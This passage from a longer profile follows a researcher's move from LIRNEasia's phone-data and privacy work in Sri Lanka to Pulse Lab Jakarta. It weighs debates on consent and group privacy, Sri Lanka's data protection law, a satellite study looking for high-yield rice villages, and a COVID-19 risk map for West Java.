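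Lokanathan told Daily FT that "what we need is partnerships around data", and that people don't usually think of data when they hear "public-private partnership". He suggested "bounded research ideas" and sandboxing, or testing in a closed setting where mistakes do limited damage. This would protect people's privacy and the companies' competitive advantage. He defended starting before anyone had settled the rules because "we won't know what the problems are, until we try".

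The interview includes no design for a sandbox, but LIRNEasia's agreements with the Sri Lankan operators come close to one. LIRNEasia (2018) reported that he also supported trusted intermediaries at a national symposium on data in March 2018, in that case to verify data that citizens submit. LIRNEasia had in effect been an intermediary between the operators and the planners.

Learning by trying can expose the data of people who don't run the trial. Contract penalties protect the operators, but their subscribers aren't party to the contract. LIRNEasia knew that contracts were not enough. At an event described in its *What does big data say about Sri Lanka* (2014), it presented draft voluntary guidelines for operators that share data. By the end of 2017 it had a draft in legal language and wanted governments and operators to consider making a legal or self-regulatory framework a "pre-condition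 for third-party use". LIRNEasia was itself a third party and had been using the records since 2013 without such a framework, which doesn't make the research wrong but shows how easily a limited trial can start before its rules are in place.

In his interview, Lokanathan raises only one concern about competition, that sharing data might expose a company's secrets to its rivals. Samarajiva's paper focuses more on companies that keep their data to themselves and use it to dominate other markets. It cites a 2014 ruling against the French energy company GDF Suez, which had used customer data from a regulated monopoly to compete unfairly in a neighbouring market. Samarajiva concludes that strict privacy rules could make this problem worse by keeping data away from smaller firms. On this view, privacy can conflict with both competition and inclusion, since a person missing from the data suffers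 no privacy harm.

### Consent and harm to groups

None of this research involved asking phone users for consent. Samarajiva argues that consent rules date from a time when people filled in forms and ticked boxes. Every call creates a record that the operator needs to run the network, so there is no natural moment to ask. Operators could put a broad consent clause into every contract, but customers would have to accept it or do without a phone. The clause would also cover only the operator's own uses and exclude everyone else, including researchers working for the public. Samarajiva would rather allow collection and regulate what happens to the data afterwards.

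This is a persuasive argument against asking permission for each use, but less so for giving people no choice at all, because an operator could tell its subscribers about a research project and let them opt out. Opt-outs would, however, add to the number of people missing from the data, which worries Lokanathan. And if consent is as impractical as Samarajiva says, it is hard to see how the public education that Lokanathan recommended in New York would help, because using a phone more responsibly doesn't stop the network from recording where it is.

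Pseudonymisation does not prevent harm to groups either. If the records showed hundreds of phones each making one short visit to an unmarked building, and other information suggested it was an illegal clinic, the police could close it without learning any patient's name. Future patients would then lose the service. Samarajiva raises a very similar case and cites the scholar Linnet Taylor's argument that anonymised data can harm groups if it reaches the wrong people.

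He nonetheless rejects a general right to group privacy. He argues that the only collective right international law recognises is that of peoples to self-determination. He adds that modern governments have to sort people into groups to direct help by district, age and gender, and that a safeguard against identifying groups would prevent this.

The second argument is a reason not to ban all group analysis, but it doesn't rule out a narrower law. Such a law could let a ministry use a phone-based poverty map to decide where to build clinics but forbid a bank to use the same map to refuse loans. Samarajiva and Lokanathan covered redlining in their 2016 report, so they knew that the same map could serve either purpose.

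### Sri Lanka's data protection framework of 2019

In 2018 the Sri Lankan government's Information and Communication Technology Agency (ICTA) asked LIRNEasia for a discussion document on protecting healthcare data. While the two organisations were preparing it, the government began drafting a general data protection law, and LIRNEasia shared early versions of the document with the ministry responsible. The government released its draft framework in mid-June 2019. A few days later LIRNEasia published the healthcare document in *Healthcare data protection in Sri Lanka* (2019), a post that appears on Lokanathan's author page, and promised comments on the general framework.

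Those comments came out in July, and his author page also lists them. But their title attributes them to LIRNEasia, as does LIRNEasia's *Implications of data protection bill for individuals, businesses and innovation* (2021). They are evidence of the organisation's position, and he may not agree with every point in them even though he posted them.

By December 2021 LIRNEasia's main worry was enforcement. It argued in a post that Sri Lanka wrote good laws but rarely carried them out well, and that a regulator without enough resources would do little more than tick boxes in the hope of satisfying the European Union. ICTA's *Data Protection Legislation* counts seven rounds of consultation on the first draft before Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Act in March 2022. *Sri Lanka Becomes the First South Asian Country To Pass Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* (2022), by the law firm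 WilmerHale, describes the Act as modelled on the EU's data protection regulation.

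## The move to Pulse Lab Jakarta and what followed

Lokanathan had left LIRNEasia for Pulse Lab Jakarta by the time Sri Lanka passed its data protection act in March 2022. A government ministry helped to run the lab, whereas in Colombo he had worked outside government and tried to interest officials in new kinds of data.

### The lab and its backers

The United Nations set up UN Global Pulse in the Secretary-General's office in about 2009 to use data analysis to protect vulnerable people. Global Pulse's director, Robert Kirkpatrick, wrote in a preface to Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) that Global Pulse hired the UN's first data scientist and built a network of labs to keep its research close to the communities concerned. The Jakarta lab dates from 2012, the year LIRNEasia began its big data programme.

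Indonesia's planning ministry, Bappenas, and the UN's resident coordinator in the country jointly chair the lab's steering committee. Australia's foreign affairs department, the main donor, also has a seat. Australia's first phase of direct funding ran from 2017 to 2019 and covered more than 60 projects and activities, according to Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Accelerating Analytic Partnerships* (2022). Australia then committed its support until 2023. LIRNEasia had needed an invitation from Sri Lanka's planners, whereas the Jakarta lab had a ministry that could ask for a tool and then use it. However, most accounts of the lab's success come from the bodies that run or fund it.

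Pulse Lab Jakarta says its staff include ethnographers as well as data scientists, and they use interviews and observation to answer questions that large datasets can't. For *After Dark*, a 2019 study with UN Women, researchers looked at how women who worked night shifts in shops and restaurants in Medan, Semarang and Surabaya got home. Thirty-seven women kept travel diaries for four days. The researchers then interviewed them in depth and accompanied a few home. How safe the women felt depended on the quality of the transport and how well they knew the area, and they had developed their own ways of protecting themselves. According to the lab's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), Medan later set up safe bus stops on the study's recommendation.

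After an earthquake in Papua New Guinea in February 2018, the lab also used phone records from the operator Digicel to estimate how many people had left their homes. It first removed subscribers who travelled more than 15 kilometres a day on average, because regular travellers can look like displaced people in such data. The estimate therefore misses any regular traveller who did have to flee.

The lab planned to study how people in Samoa moved during a cyclone, but buying a server and installing it at the phone company took so long that the team missed the cyclone season. LIRNEasia had run into the same kind of practical trouble in Dhaka.

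### From Colombo to Jakarta

LIRNEasia had links with UN Global Pulse well before Lokanathan changed jobs. According to LIRNEasia's *Chair reappointed to UN Global Pulse Expert Group on Governance of Data and AI* (2019), Samarajiva had belonged to UN Global Pulse's privacy advisory group since it began in 2014 and stayed on when it expanded to cover AI. UN Global Pulse had also reported on Lokanathan's April 2018 talk in New York. LIRNEasia's staff page lists the Jakarta lab among the organizations he had advised, mentored or served on committees for, so he may well have worked with the lab before it hired him, though these links don't explain why he moved.

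Lokanathan probably moved to Pulse Lab Jakarta in the second half of 2019. His biography for the UN's data forum in Dubai in October 2018 lists him as leader of LIRNEasia's big data team, and his LIRNEasia author page lists posts from June and July 2019. In *Identifying Potential Positive Deviants (PDs) Across Rice Producing Areas in Indonesia* (June 2020), Albanna, Burra and Dyer thanked him under his new title, Data Innovation and Policy Lead, for "intellectual guidance and mentorship throughout the project". The lab had already listed that project among its activities for 2019, although "throughout" may be loose wording and he could have begun by advising from outside.

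A 2020 biography from the ITU gives the same title and adds that he had been a visiting lecturer in transport and logistics at the University of Moratuwa, whose researchers had worked with him on the commuting studies. It describes his old LIRNEasia programme as "big data and AI for development", while the Dubai biography mentions only big data. The studies were the same, so people in the field had probably changed how they described their work.

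There is little evidence of what he did day to day. On 29 July 2020 the lab's "Data Innovation and Policy Lead" spoke at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. The lab's report doesn't name the speaker, but Lokanathan had held that title the month before. The panel discussed whether institutions in the Global South could survive the "GovTech onslaught" (GovTech is technology for governments). According to Pulse Lab Jakarta, the speaker explained how digital tools could help with COVID-19 "with appropriate checks and governance". That sounds more cautious than Lokanathan did in 2018, when he defended starting before anyone had settled the rules, but a one-sentence summary is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

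His new employer did have privacy rules, at least in writing. In October 2018 a UN management committee adopted privacy principles for the whole UN system, which Pulse Lab Jakarta reprinted in its 2019 report. Under these principles, UN bodies should use personal data only for specified purposes and keep it only as long as those purposes require. They don't always need consent, because they can rely on other grounds such as their mandate, so a phone user in a UN study may have no more say over how their data is used than one in a LIRNEasia study.

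The principles go further on harm to groups than Samarajiva wanted to, because they allow UN bodies to apply the same standards to non-personal data when its use could put a group at risk. But the committee only "encouraged" UN organisations to follow the principles.

### The search for exceptional rice villages

The rice study is the one project on which colleagues credit Lokanathan by name. He was a mentor, while the method and results were the work of Albanna and her co-authors. They wanted to find villages that grew much more rice than others in similar conditions. This approach, called positive deviance, assumes that a few people facing a common problem have already found a better way to handle it that others can copy. Its best-known success was in Vietnam, where it helped an estimated 50,000 malnourished children. Finding these exceptional people usually requires expensive surveys,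 and the researchers tried to narrow the search with existing data.

Indonesia's 2013 farm census did not record yields, so Albanna and colleagues instead used satellite measurements of how green each village's rice land was at its peak between January and April 2013. Of 41,664 rice-growing villages, 17,517 had usable data. The researchers sorted these into 15 groups with similar temperature, rainfall and area of rice. Within each group, they looked for villages that were unusually green and, in a separate test, for villages that were much greener than a statistical model predicted from official data such as the age of the farmers and the number of floods.

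As an invented example, suppose a village scores 0.70 for greenness in a group where most score about 0.50. It passes the first test. If the model predicts 0.68 because the village has young farmers and no floods, the village fails the second test, since known advantages explain its score. If the model predicts only 0.52, the farmers may be doing something the census doesn't record, and the village is worth a visit.

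The first test picked out 144 villages and the second 539, with 32 passing both. That agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both tests depend on the same measure of greenness, which may not mean rice. Across the groups that contained the 32 villages, the highest-ranked predictor of a green village was that its households also did plantation farming. In satellite photographs, the researchers found rice in 29 of the 32 villages and only forest or plantation in the other three. Many of the 29 had other vegetation in or around the rice fields.

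A further check gave the most impressive numbers, but it included none of the 32 villages that had passed both tests. The researchers trained a neural network on weather and greenness from 2001 to 2012, then used it to predict greenness in early 2013. Most of the land was greener than predicted in 18 of 19 exceptional villages, but in only 251 of 580 ordinary ones. The researchers ran this check in the two groups where their earlier model had worked best, and the 19 exceptional villages there had passed only the second test. The researchers had therefore already selected them for being greener than predicted in that same season.

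The study included no visits to villages, so it can't show that any of the 32 harvested more rice, or why. Albanna and colleagues acknowledge this and present the villages as places to investigate. Cutting 17,517 villages to 32 could save a survey team a lot of money even if many of the 32 were ordinary. But the data was seven years old by then, and a village's farming can change a lot in that time.

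Others took up the method before anyone had tested it in the field in Indonesia. The data lab of GIZ, the German development agency, which had paid for the study, went on to start pilots in Niger, Somaliland, Ecuador and Mexico with the UN Development Programme and the University of Manchester. The *DPPD Handbook* (2021), the DPPD initiative's guide to the method, lists the Jakarta lab as one of the network's four founding institutions.

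### A COVID-19 risk map for West Java

In 2020 the lab helped West Java, Indonesia's most populous province, decide where to impose and lift COVID-19 restrictions. It worked with Jabar Digital Service (the province's digital unit), Bappenas and UNICEF. Lokanathan was probably at the lab by then, but the lab's report does not name any individual researchers for the project.

The lab took four measures from a 2018 census of villages: transport, slum areas, meeting places and sanitation. The first three raised a village's score for "transmission potential", and good sanitation lowered it. The census had no figures for population density, so the lab added them from Facebook's free population maps, the kind that had made some of LIRNEasia's estimates redundant. It then combined each village's transmission potential with its number of cases to calculate its "transmission risk".

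Under this formula, a village with no reported cases has zero risk, however crowded it is. That is a serious weakness early in an epidemic, when a village may have no recorded cases because nobody there has been tested. Lokanathan had made the same point about phone data in 2018, when he urged people to ask who was missing from it. The lab knew case data was patchy, since its own survey in May 2020 found clear public reporting in only 20 of Indonesia's 34 provinces. West Java was one of the better provinces for reporting, and officials could still use the potential score for villages without cases.

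The lab checked the Facebook population figures against a 2018 household survey and found a correlation of 0.98 at the district and city level. This is good evidence for the population figures, but it doesn't show whether the map served its main purpose. To test that, the lab would have needed to check whether villages with high scores later had more cases.

There is better evidence that officials used this map than LIRNEasia had for its work on the Megapolis plan. According to Pulse Lab Jakarta, the province displayed the map on the main screens of its command centre, and its COVID-19 task force used it to contact high-risk villages directly. Jabar Digital Service later added information about schools to help with decisions on reopening them, which suggests that it found the map useful. These details come from the lab, but its report also quotes Jabar Digital Service's head of implementation,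 Biondi Sanda Sima, who praised the lab's expertise and its connections with the planning ministry. A partner quoted in Pulse Lab Jakarta's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) was more reserved, and thought the map might need several improvements to fit the pandemic at that stage.

The West Java project matched a wider change at the lab. In its early years, the lab built many prototypes to show sceptical officials what was possible. By 2020 it was taking on fewer projects and spending more time getting partners to adopt them, and it had begun to call itself an "analytic partnerships accelerator". Lokanathan had called for a similar shift in New York in 2018. The lab's report describes the change as a collective decision, so he may have influenced it or just agreed with it.

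The lab also began giving technical support to a research programme on AI and COVID-19, with nine grantees working in 18 countries. One of the programme's two funders was IDRC, which had also funded LIRNEasia.

### After Jakarta

LIRNEasia lists Lokanathan as an alumnus and the Jakarta post as a previous position, but its page doesn't give the date he left or any later job.

The lab still used the name Pulse Lab Jakarta in its *Annual Report 2022*. It has since become UN Global Pulse's Asia Pacific hub, which is still based in Jakarta but supports UN resident coordinators across the region. UN Global Pulse also has staff working on DISHA, a project that estimates poverty and displacement from phone data. LIRNEasia had already tried to estimate poverty this way in Sri Lanka, and the Jakarta lab had tried to estimate displacement in Papua New Guinea. In Colombo, LIRNEasia's Data, Algorithms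 and Policy team, led by Merl Chandana, continues the organization's data research.
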